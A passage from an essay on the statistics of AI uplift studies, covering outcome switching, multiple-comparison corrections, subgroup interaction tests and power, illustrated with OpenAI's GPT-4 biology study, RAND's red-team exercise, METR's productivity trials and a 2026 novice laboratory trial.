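The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI changed task time by −18% for 10 developers from the original trial (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates are speedups, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the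 pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

Even time became hard to measure when some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited, because it was unclear how many hours to log for each. METR called its new data very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown. An outcome measure that works well now may therefore work poorly with later AI tools.

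Researchers may return to surveys as such trials get harder to run, but perceived productivity can differ from actual productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the period of the original trial, which found a slowdown. The two results do not strictly conflict, since value is not the same as speed and the participants were different. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had past findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity in mind.

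### Outcome switching

Because different measures of the same work can disagree this much, researchers who choose one after seeing the results can often find a favourable answer. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones planned without telling the reader. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* distinguishes four forms: leaving out a planned primary outcome, demoting it to secondary, promoting a secondary outcome to primary, and adding a primary outcome that was never registered.

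Researchers running an uplift study could present any of several outcomes as the natural measure, including accuracy, completeness, the share of people who score at least 7 and the share who score at least 8. If they test five independent outcomes and the AI system has no effect, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 0.05 level. If they report only that one, readers see what looks like an ordinary significant result.

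Outcome switching remains common in medicine despite years of rules against it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol or registry entry written before the trial began.

| COMPare's count | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials checked | 67 |
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 (87%) |
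| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365 (5.4 per trial) |

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, reporting standards that require authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The counts do not show how many of the changes were made to get a better result. Some were probably careless, and a missing secondary outcome is less serious than a replaced primary one. But an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials where researchers had checked.

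Changing an outcome can be legitimate, for example if a measure turns out not to work or a better one becomes available. COMPare counted a change as correct reporting if the authors had declared it, and the team declared two outcomes that it had added to its own study. Readers can judge the reason for a declared change, but only if there is a dated plan to compare with the published report.

### Naming the primary outcome in advance

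"We will measure accuracy" is too vague to prevent switching, because it leaves open which tasks count, how to combine them and whether to use a cut-off. CONSORT asks for outcomes to be "completely defined", including how and when researchers assess them. For the GPT-4 study, a sufficient entry in a public registry might have read:

*The primary outcome is each expert's average accuracy over all five tasks, weighted equally. Two graders who do not know the participant's arm will score each task from 1 to 10 using the attached rubric, and we will average their scores. A task left blank scores 1. We will compare everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, using a one-sided t-test at 0.05.*

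That entry would have settled in advance whether the main test was of total accuracy, and whether it covered the experts or all participants. The report could still include the other outcomes, labelled as secondary.

The plan should also state how large a gap would matter in practice, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking subject experts and decision-makers before the study how well the tasks represent the real activity, and registering what different results would imply. If they agree beforehand that a gain of one point would justify extra safeguards, it is harder to call that gain mild after seeing the results.

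Testing the measure on a few sample answers before registration can reveal a rubric that rewards length or a task so hard that everyone fails. If the researchers have to change the measure partway through the study, *Principles and Guidelines* asks them to report the results under both the old and new versions.

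## Deciding when to correct for multiple comparisons

Researchers who name one primary outcome and test it once at the 0.05 level have a 5% chance of a false positive if the AI has no effect. Most uplift studies run more than one test. OpenAI compared its arms on every measure, for each task and each cohort, and each comparison added to the chance of at least one false positive. Correcting for this makes real effects harder to detect, and statisticians have disagreed for decades about when correction is worthwhile.

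### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the AI has no effect on any outcome. A single test at 0.05 then gives the right answer, a non-significant result, 95% of the time. Two independent tests both give the right answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of the time, and m independent tests all do so with probability 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^m

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
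|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The family is the set of tests over which the analyst wants to control that chance. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) puts the rate for ten tests at 22% instead of 40%, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour and allows a 2.5% chance of such an error per test.

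The formula overstates the problem when the same people produce all the results, because false positives then come in clusters. Five tests still produce 0.25 false positives per study on average, but fewer studies have any. For five one-sided tests, the chance of at least one falls like this:

| Correlation between the five test results | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
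| 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

In the running example, where the correlation between tasks is 0.4, the risk of a false positive is still more than three times the intended 5%. Correlation doesn't reduce the risk from testing experts and students separately, because they are different people and their results are independent.

### Three correction procedures

Suppose a study has five outcomes, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.20. Without a correction, the first four are significant. The three most common procedures compare these p-values with different thresholds:

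| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant |
| 0.012 | 0.01, not significant | 0.0125, significant | 0.02, significant |
| 0.021 | 0.01, not significant | 0.0167, not significant | 0.03, significant |
| 0.035 | 0.01, not significant | Testing has stopped | 0.04, significant |
| 0.20 | 0.01, not significant | Testing has stopped | 0.05, not significant |
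| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.01 here, and only the smallest p-value meets it. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and comparing the result with 0.05 leads to the same conclusions. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) does this for ten characteristics of cancer patients and deliberately leaves the results uncapped, so a p-value of 0.35 becomes 3.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an adjusted value above 1 means there is no evidence of a difference.

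Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate whatever the correlation between tests, because the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But it becomes stricter than necessary as the correlation rises. If the five tests were perfectly correlated, it would hold the family-wise error rate at 1% instead of the intended 5%.

Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, 0.05 ÷ 5. If that result passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4, then the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on until one fails. The thresholds can loosen because the first significant result was either a false positive, in which case the error has already happened, or a real effect, which leaves only four outcomes that could produce a false positive.

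Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni, needs no extra assumptions and never finds fewer significant results. In *Some Desirable Properties of the Bonferroni Correction*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2018) accept that more powerful methods exist but still see a case for reporting results by the Bonferroni standard, perhaps alongside other measures. Holm is the better default for most studies. It would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant, because its first step is identical to Bonferroni's and none of them passed that step.

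The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure provides a weaker guarantee, controlling the false discovery rate, which is the average share of significant results that are false positives. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so is every smaller one. Here the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.04, so four results are significant.

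Holm's correction keeps the chance that a study has any false positives to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows a higher chance, but on average at most 5% of a study's significant results are false positives, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many outcomes for leads to study further, where one wrong lead among 20 does little harm. It suits a release decision less well if a single significant result could change the outcome.

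### Designs that need less correction

Researchers can avoid much of this loss of power by planning. One option is to test outcomes in a prespecified order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first that is not significant. No correction is necessary because each outcome is tested only if every earlier one was significant. But a poor choice of order can waste a strong result. In the FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second does not count as significant, although it would have easily passed a Bonferroni correction.

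Researchers can also divide the 0.05 unequally among outcomes. The FDA allows this if they fix the shares beforehand, for example according to how important each outcome is. An uplift study could assign 0.04 to the experts' total accuracy and split the remaining 0.01 among the other outcomes. The running example's one-sided p-value of 0.037 would then be significant, which it would not be under an equal split between just two outcomes (0.025 each).

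A global test combines the outcomes before testing them, most simply by averaging, for example, five tasks into one accuracy score. This needs no correction because there is only one test. MPOG (2025), a research network in anaesthesia, recommends choosing a primary outcome or a global measure over correcting p-values, with Benjamini-Hochberg as an option for those who still need a correction. A significant global result doesn't identify which tasks improved, so researchers who also want to make claims about single tasks need to plan and correct those tests separately.

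Researchers who need a separate result for each of several correlated tasks can set the significance threshold from the data. They keep each person's five scores together, shuffle the labels that show who had the AI, recalculate the five t-values and record the largest. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large that maximum tends to be by chance. An observed t-value is significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded maximums. This method accounts for the correlation between tasks, so it loses less power than Bonferroni. The FDA cautions that such methods usually need large samples and can produce too many false positives if the scores in the two arms have differently shaped distributions.

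Correction is also unnecessary when success requires an effect on every outcome, because extra tests then make a false claim less likely. However, this requirement also makes real effects harder to establish. In an FDA example with two independent outcomes, each with 80% power, the chance of succeeding on both is only 64%. With five such outcomes, it would be 33%. A study that had to show uplift on all five stages of a process would therefore need many more participants than one that tested the average across stages.

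### The argument over whether to correct at all

Rothman (1990) argued against correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. If the AI has no effect on an outcome, the test of that outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive however many other tests researchers run. More tests lead to more errors only because they lead to more statements. Rothman described correction as an insurance policy against false positives and objected that it makes researchers miss real effects. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

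Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that a correction makes the interpretation of one result depend on what else the researchers tested. A doctor wouldn't decide that a patient's low red-cell measurement was normal because the lab had also counted the platelets. Perneger also asked whether the family of tests to correct for should include only those in one article, also those in later articles on the same data, or every test the researchers run in their lives.

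This is a real difficulty for uplift studies. OpenAI's measures, tasks and cohorts imply 50 tests, but the company also compared how many people reached each of four accuracy cut-offs on every task in both cohorts, which adds another 40. Counting all 90 would lower the Bonferroni threshold from 0.001 to about 0.0006, and the mathematics doesn't determine which threshold is right.

An outcome that passes the Bonferroni threshold is significant in its own right, and the limit on false positives holds even when some of the other effects are real. Perneger was wrong to claim that Bonferroni can show only that two groups differ on something, without showing what. As Frane points out, that limitation applies to a single overall test, not to a set of corrected tests.

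*When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (Rubin, 2021) argues that whether researchers need a correction depends on what they claim. Rubin used a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one only for green. The scientists need a correction if they claim that at least one colour causes acne, because any of the 20 results could have supported that claim. Rubin thinks they don't need one to claim that green jelly beans cause acne, because only one test concerned green ones and researchers needn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

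Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, used this to criticize a common practice. Researchers often apply a correction designed for the "at least one" claim and then draw conclusions only about individual outcomes. In his view, the correction lowers their statistical power and guards only against errors in a claim they don't make.

The statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) objected to Rubin's logic in a published review. Under Rubin's rule, the scientists could claim that green jelly beans cause acne but not that at least one colour does, even though the second claim follows from the first. Goeman also rejected the idea that corrections matter only if every effect might be zero. If two of the 20 colours caused acne, uncorrected tests would still produce at least one false claim about the other colours 60% of the time, compared with 64% if none did.

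Much of this disagreement depends on how researchers chose the outcome they name. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, researchers who always base their claim on accuracy will make a false claim in 5% of studies. Those who report whichever outcome is significant will make one in 23%, even though each claim names one outcome and cites one test. Rubin's rule works for an outcome that researchers would have reported whatever the result, but not for one they picked because it was significant, as with the green jelly beans. Goeman allows that uncorrected tests could be defensible if researchers presented every result side by side with equal emphasis.

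### What each kind of error costs

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Sander Greenland's *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) argues that people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about corrections, because the right choice is extremely sensitive to these harms and researchers seldom state them.

In the running example, suppose there are 100 evaluations of AI systems that truly add 0.88 points and 100 of systems that add nothing. A one-sided test at 0.05 misses about 44 of the real effects and gives 5 false alarms. Correcting for two tests by halving the threshold to 0.025 prevents 2 or 3 of the false alarms but misses about 13 more real effects, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least five times as bad as a miss. If useless systems were ten times as common as useful ones, the correction would prevent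 about 25 false alarms for the same 13 extra misses, and would be much easier to justify.

A very strict correction fits badly with OpenAI's concern about missing risks. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, say that Bonferroni suits only unusual cases where real effects are rare, false positives are much worse than misses, and power of a few per cent per test is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.001, OpenAI's tests would have about that little power. If GPT-4 truly added 0.88 points on one task, and scores on that task had the standard deviation of 2.36 assumed earlier, a test with 25 people per arm would detect the effect about 3% of the time. The observed gap would need to be at least about 2.2 points to be significant.

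Greenland and Hofman are just as critical of never correcting, which they consider very misleading in exploratory research. They prefer multilevel models, which estimate all the effects together and pull extreme results towards the average. Suppose the AI arm leads by 2 points on one task and by 0.88 on average, and the model attributes half the variation between tasks to chance. It would then estimate the gain on that task at 1.44 points, halfway between the two. In another review, Greenland (2022) agreed with Rubin's position but deducted one of five stars because Rubin had not discussed this compromise. Multilevel models are a good option for a study with many tasks. With only five, the data show little about how much the true effects vary, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

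### Verdicts on the running example

The table applies several testing plans to the running example. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so the family of 50 in the last row is an inference. The table also assumes that the students' scores have the same standard deviation of 1.7, which makes the one-sided p-value for their 0.25-point gap about 0.30.

| Plan for testing total accuracy | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
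|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only, one-sided | 0.037 | 0.05 | Significant |
| Experts only, two-sided | 0.073 | 0.05 | Not significant |
| Experts only, at the FDA's usual one-sided level | 0.037 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| Success in either cohort counts | 0.037 for experts | 0.025 | Not significant |
| Experts first, then students | 0.037, then 0.30 | 0.05 | Significant for experts |
| Students first, then experts | 0.30 | 0.05 | Not significant, and testing stops |
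| Both cohorts pooled | About 0.05 | 0.05 | Too close to call |
| Experts, as one of five measures | 0.037 | 0.01 | Not significant |
| Experts, as one of 50 tests | 0.037 | 0.001 | Not significant |

Whether the pooled test is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the assumed standard deviation. With an average gap of about 0.57 points, a standard deviation of 1.65 would give a p-value of 0.045, and one of 1.75 would give 0.055.

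Researchers could defend any of these plans if they chose it before seeing the data. An analyst who chose afterwards could get a significant or a nonsignificant result from the same scores. The experts' gap is 0.88 points in every row that tests experts separately, so a reader who learns only whether a result was significant learns more about the plan than about the size of the gap.

### Was OpenAI wrong to correct?

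Marcus is right that a single question fixed in advance needs no correction, and the FDA takes the same position on a trial with one pre-specified primary outcome. Marcus also wrote that Bonferroni suits uncorrelated tests. OpenAI's tests were probably correlated, because the same participants did all five tasks.

The study's emphasis on accuracy gives Marcus some support. OpenAI lists accuracy first among its measures and used it alone to analyze high scores. But OpenAI did not report choosing accuracy as the main measure in advance. It wrote the report after seeing the results, and it describes all five measures as ways of finding out whether GPT-4 improved performance. It could therefore have emphasized completeness instead if that measure had shown the larger gap.

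Even with accuracy agreed as the outcome, the analyst would still have had to choose whether to test the experts, the students or everyone together, which in the running example give p-values of 0.037, 0.30 and about 0.05. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem if they would have run a different one on different data. Seeing the results may make a test look like the obvious choice when it wasn't beforehand.

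Marcus doesn't address another argument for correcting. OpenAI meant its study to be a tripwire that it could use repeatedly. It doesn't say what result would have triggered the tripwire, but if significant uplift on any measure, for any task or cohort, would have been enough, then the study was testing the claim that at least one outcome had improved. Even Rubin requires a correction for that claim. Perneger also accepts corrections for repeated decisions of this kind, which he compares to a factory that takes 20 samples from each batch of light bulbs and rejects the batch if any one sample looks bad. That factory would throw away too many good batches. With 50 independent, uncorrected tests, a harmless model would trigger such a tripwire 92% of the time.

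So Marcus went too far in calling the correction a misanalysis. It was a legitimate way to handle 50 comparisons when the report identified no main one, but it made the study a poor tripwire because it left little chance of detecting a moderate effect. One test of the experts' average accuracy, fixed beforehand, would have kept the risk of a false alarm at 5% and had about a 56% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points. That supports Marcus's proposal for the next study. Hong and colleagues, who pre-registered their analysis, made no correction in the 2026 laboratory trial.

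Marcus describes the correction as the opposite of p-hacking, and Greenland (2026) describes a parallel in medicine. In *Reforming Statistics*, he uses the term "null hacking" for choosing an analysis that makes an effect look non-significant. His example is a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. When the researchers switched to another method of adjustment, the estimated hazard ratio (the rate of autism in exposed children divided by the rate in the others) barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.61. But its 95% interval widened from 1.17–2.17 to 0.997–2.59, just enough to include a ratio of 1, which means no difference.

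OpenAI's correction also changed whether the result was statistically significant, but not the estimated effect. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the correction for that reason, and the company disclosed in footnote C what the result would have been without it. But OpenAI should have put this in the main text, with the exact p-value for total accuracy and the number of tests in the family, so that readers could apply whichever correction they thought appropriate.

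## Comparing experts with novices and other subgroups

In the running example, the experts' gap is significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.037, and the students' gap is not, with one of about 0.30. These results don't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because neither test compares the two gaps. That comparison requires an interaction test, which tests whether the effect of the AI differs between subgroups.

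### Significant in one group but not the other

Andrew Gelman's *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005) uses two imaginary experiments to show why it is a mistake to conclude that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant (p = 0.012), but the second is not, at only one standard error from zero. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Gelman wrote the article shortly after seeing a leading political scientist make this mistake in a talk and a psychologist make it in a paper.

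The problem also arises when two p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If the two come from identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is about 1.1 times its standard error, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

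The same calculation for the GPT-4 study needs a standard deviation for each cohort. If it is 1.7 points in both, the results are:

| Comparison | Gap in accuracy | Standard error | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI arm minus control | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.073 |
| Students, AI arm minus control | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Experts' gap minus students' gap | 0.63 | 0.68 | About 0.35 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains between experts and students runs from about −0.7 to 2.0 points, so the data are compatible with experts gaining two points more than students and also with students gaining more than experts. The lack of a significant difference doesn't depend much on the assumed standard deviation, which would have to be below about 0.8 points in both cohorts to change that result.

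Testing each group separately often gives one significant result and one non-significant result, even when the AI helps both groups equally. Suppose GPT-4's true effect was to add 0.88 points for both experts and students. Each group's one-sided test would have 56% power, so exactly one of the two would be significant 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 49% of the time. An analyst who treated that pattern as proof that the effects differ would be wrong in about half of such studies.

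### Other differences between the cohorts

Even a significant interaction in this study would have been hard to attribute to expertise. Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so a larger gain for them could have come from their knowledge, the model, or both.

Students got more refusals than experts, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how refusals are counted. OpenAI searched the conversations for refusal wording and found it in 30 student conversations (about 10%) and 3 expert ones (about 1%). When it used GPT-4 to classify the responses instead, the model flagged 28 from students and 17 from experts. Both counts include some technical errors.

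The cohorts differed in other ways. About half the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but said its samples were too small for a firm conclusion. The experts also worked at a secure site where staff took their phones.

The students were not typical novices either. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. But it noted that on two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. Someone could cite that result to argue that AI helps novices most, or just as easily cite the average gains to argue the opposite.

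Later readers have been less careful. A 2026 review of biological uplift studies reports that the experts were "uplifted twice as much as the students" and uses this as evidence that experts benefit more than people with moderate experience, but it gives no test of the difference. The experts' gain was twice the students' for completeness (0.82 against 0.41) but 3.5 times the students' for accuracy. Such ratios are very unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. In the running example, the interval for the students' accuracy gain runs from about −0.7 to 1.2 points, so the data can't establish that the students' accuracy improved.

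A better design would give both cohorts the same versions of the model, as OpenAI did in its later trial of GPT-4o. That would separate the effect of expertise from that of refusals, but the cohorts would still differ in age, training and habits of using AI. An interaction test can show that an AI system helps one group more, but not which of the group's characteristics is responsible.

### Why interactions need so many people

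When experts and students each make up half the sample, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between AI's effect on experts and its effect on students) is twice that of the average effect. In a study of N people, half with AI and half without, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The effect within one cohort is estimated from only half the people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one cohort's effect from the other's adds the two variances, which doubles the variance again. The interaction therefore has four times the variance of the average effect and a standard error of 4σ/√N. With 100 people and a σ of 1.7 points, the standard errors are 0.34 points for the average effect and 0.68 for the interaction.

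Making up for the doubled standard error takes four times as many people if the interaction is as large as the average effect, and 4² = 16 times as many if it is half as large. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) works through three cases with the same average effect:

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the average effect |
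|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default, since a treatment that helps people in general will usually help most groups by fairly similar amounts. One commenter on the post found that assumption contentious, and it is open to challenge in AI studies. If a chatbot is useless to people who can't recognise its mistakes, the third row may be closer to the truth. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to plan for about four times the sample, which is enough only if the interaction is as large as the average effect.

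A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. The few interaction estimates that reach significance will be badly exaggerated, because only unusually large ones can. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates average more than three times the true interaction.

If the true average gain in the GPT-4 study were 0.57 points and the standard deviation were 1.7, a two-sided test would need about 285 people in total for 80% power. Detecting a true difference of 0.63 points between the experts' and students' average gains would take about 915. With 100 participants, OpenAI would have had roughly a 15% chance of detecting that difference.

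Analysts usually test interactions with a regression, and its output is also easy to misread. If an analyst codes students as 0 and experts as 1, the coefficient for AI access will be 0.25 and the interaction coefficient will be 0.63. The 0.25 is the effect of GPT-4 for students alone, but it is easily mistaken for the overall effect. Coding the cohorts as −0.5 and 0.5 makes the AI coefficient 0.57, the average of the two gains, and leaves the interaction coefficient unchanged.

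### Searching for subgroups

Looking through many subgroups can produce misleading results, as a famous medical trial shows. ISIS-2, published in 1988, tested aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut deaths from vascular causes over five weeks by about a fifth, from 11.8% to 9.4%. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra, though the increase was not statistically significant, and reduced them by 28% among everyone else (p < 0.00001).

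The investigators meant this as a warning. The overall result is the best estimate of the benefit for each star sign, so doctors should not withhold aspirin from Libras.

An interaction test would not have solved this problem, because testing the two groups against each other gives a p-value of roughly 0.002, which looks like strong evidence that star signs matter. That p-value does not account for the 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12. A Bonferroni correction for 66 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0008, and the result would no longer be significant. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, the two worst-looking of 12 equal groups would differ from the other ten by about 2.1 standard errors on average, which is enough to pass an uncorrected test at 0.05.

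Uplift researchers can look for differences by age, education, field of study, previous use of AI, scores on reasoning tests and many other characteristics. They have a motive to do so, because a study with a disappointing average result can still yield a publishable claim about some group. Gelman calls interactions used this way an "escape valve". Expertise is a much more plausible reason than astrological sign for AI to help some people more, so it deserves a planned test. But after seeing the results, researchers can easily find a plausible explanation for almost any subgroup difference.

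Subgroups are worth examining because an average can hide harm to some participants, and because in biosecurity it matters a great deal whether AI helps beginners or people who are already close to succeeding. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the subgroups in advance, using an interaction test instead of testing each subgroup separately, and labelling unplanned comparisons as exploratory. It also recommends measuring people's expertise before assigning them to arms, and randomising within each level of expertise so that the arms are comparable.

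### RAND's teams

The difficulty is greater when participants work in teams. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams of three played attackers. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, which four biology experts and four security experts scored for feasibility.

| Resources | Teams | People |
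|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 12 |
| Internet and model A | 5 | 15 |
| Internet and model B | 6 | 18 |

On average, teams with model A scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with model B scored slightly higher. Neither difference was significant. Concluding that model B helps and model A gets in the way would require a direct comparison of the two. Each team produced one plan, so that comparison has 11 data points, however many people or judges were involved. With five teams against six, the averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to be significant in a two-sided test. The 0.88-point gap in the running example is about half a standard deviation.

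Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. They suggested using more teams and making sure their skills were more similar.

RAND also added three teams to the original 12 to learn whether prior knowledge changes how much a model helps. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and the third knew language models well but lacked biological and operational experience. All three had access to a model, and there were no internet-only teams with matching backgrounds, so RAND could not estimate how much the model had helped them. Estimating the effect in a subgroup requires a control arm from that subgroup, and comparing the effects in two subgroups requires a control arm for each.

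Comparisons between studies can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI suggested several reasons why its conclusion differed from RAND's, including its larger sample, its use of individuals instead of teams, and its use of a model that did not refuse. Any of these could matter, but both studies found non-significant differences, and nobody has shown that the underlying effects differ.

### Interaction tests in the 2026 laboratory trial

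Hong and colleagues followed a sounder procedure in their trial of 153 novices. They tested whether several characteristics changed the effect of LLM access, and specified most of these tests before they learned who was in which arm. They called the analysis exploratory and limited it to the cell culture task because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

Their results show how this mistake can arise. Nonverbal reasoning scores had almost the same association with success in both arms. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.95 in the internet arm and by 1.84 in the LLM arm (interaction p = 0.90). But the association was significant only in the internet arm (p = 0.020, compared with p = 0.075 in the LLM arm). A reader who compared only those two p-values could conclude, without support,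 that AI makes up for weaker reasoning skills.

The table gives each interaction as a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the characteristic does not change the effect of LLM access, and a ratio of 2 means the odds ratio for LLM access doubles with each standard deviation increase in the characteristic. The last column is calculated from the width of the published intervals.

| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | p-value | Ratio detectable with 80% power |
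|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 | About 3.5 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 | About 2.7 |
| Prior LLM experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 | About 2.8 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 | About 3.6 |

The last column is based on the standard error, which equals log(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92, using the limits of the interval. For biology experience, the standard error is 0.35. An effect needs to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for 80% power, which is 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, or a ratio of about 2.7 (equivalently, 1/2.7 in the other direction).

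These interactions are very large. LLM access multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8 overall. If that figure applied to someone with average biology experience, a ratio of 2.7 would make it 4.8 for someone one standard deviation above average and 0.67 for someone one standard deviation below. If both had a 55% chance of success with the internet alone, LLM access would raise the more experienced person's chance to about 86% and lower the less experienced person's to about 45%. The trial could reliably detect an interaction this large, but could easily miss a smaller one. Hong and colleagues wrote that they had "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects", which is accurate but isn't evidence that the effects were the same.

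Two of the characteristics were also measured after random assignment. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 did so, which leaves out many of those who had dropped out. They made their YouTube searches during the trial, and having an LLM may have changed how many they made. Comparing people by behaviour that the AI can influence loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also had not planned the YouTube analysis in advance.

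The estimate for biology experience is the opposite of the GPT-4 study's, with less experienced people gaining more from AI, but it is also far from significant. Most participants (84%) scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The test therefore compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, and it provides little evidence about how much an expert would gain.

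## Working out what a non-significant result rules out

A comparison can be non-significant because the AI makes little difference, or because the study is too small to detect the difference it makes. The p-value alone does not distinguish between these explanations. In the running example, the two-sided p-value of 0.073 is not significant, yet the data fit a true uplift of 1.5 points better than they fit no uplift. The observed gap of 0.88 points is 1.8 standard errors from zero and 1.3 standard errors from 1.5 points.

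Researchers still often describe non-significant differences as if they showed that two groups were the same. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of people without expertise, found large gains from AI on most of its tests. The exception was a virology benchmark on which the control arm scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, which the paper calls "statistically similar". To justify that phrase, the confidence interval for the difference must be narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

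### How large an effect the study could detect

Power depends on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows, so it is best to calculate it for several possibilities. These figures assume 25 people per arm, a standard deviation of 1.7 and one-sided tests:

| True uplift | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 27% | 2% |
| 0.88 points | 56% | 9% |
| 1 point | 66% | 13% |
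| 1.5 points | 92% | 45% |
| 2 points | 99% | 81% |

The 0.001 column matters because a correction for 50 tests would give that threshold. At that threshold, the study has a good chance of detecting an uplift only if it is at least about 2 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. This agrees with OpenAI's warning that its study could detect only very large effects.

Raising the power to 80% for a true uplift of 0.88 points takes more people, and how many depends on the threshold:

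| Test | Smallest significant gap with 25 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 0.05 | 0.81 points | 47 |
| Two-sided, 0.05 | 0.97 points | 60 |
| Two-sided, 0.005 | 1.41 points | 102 |
| One-sided, 0.001 | 1.57 points | 118 |

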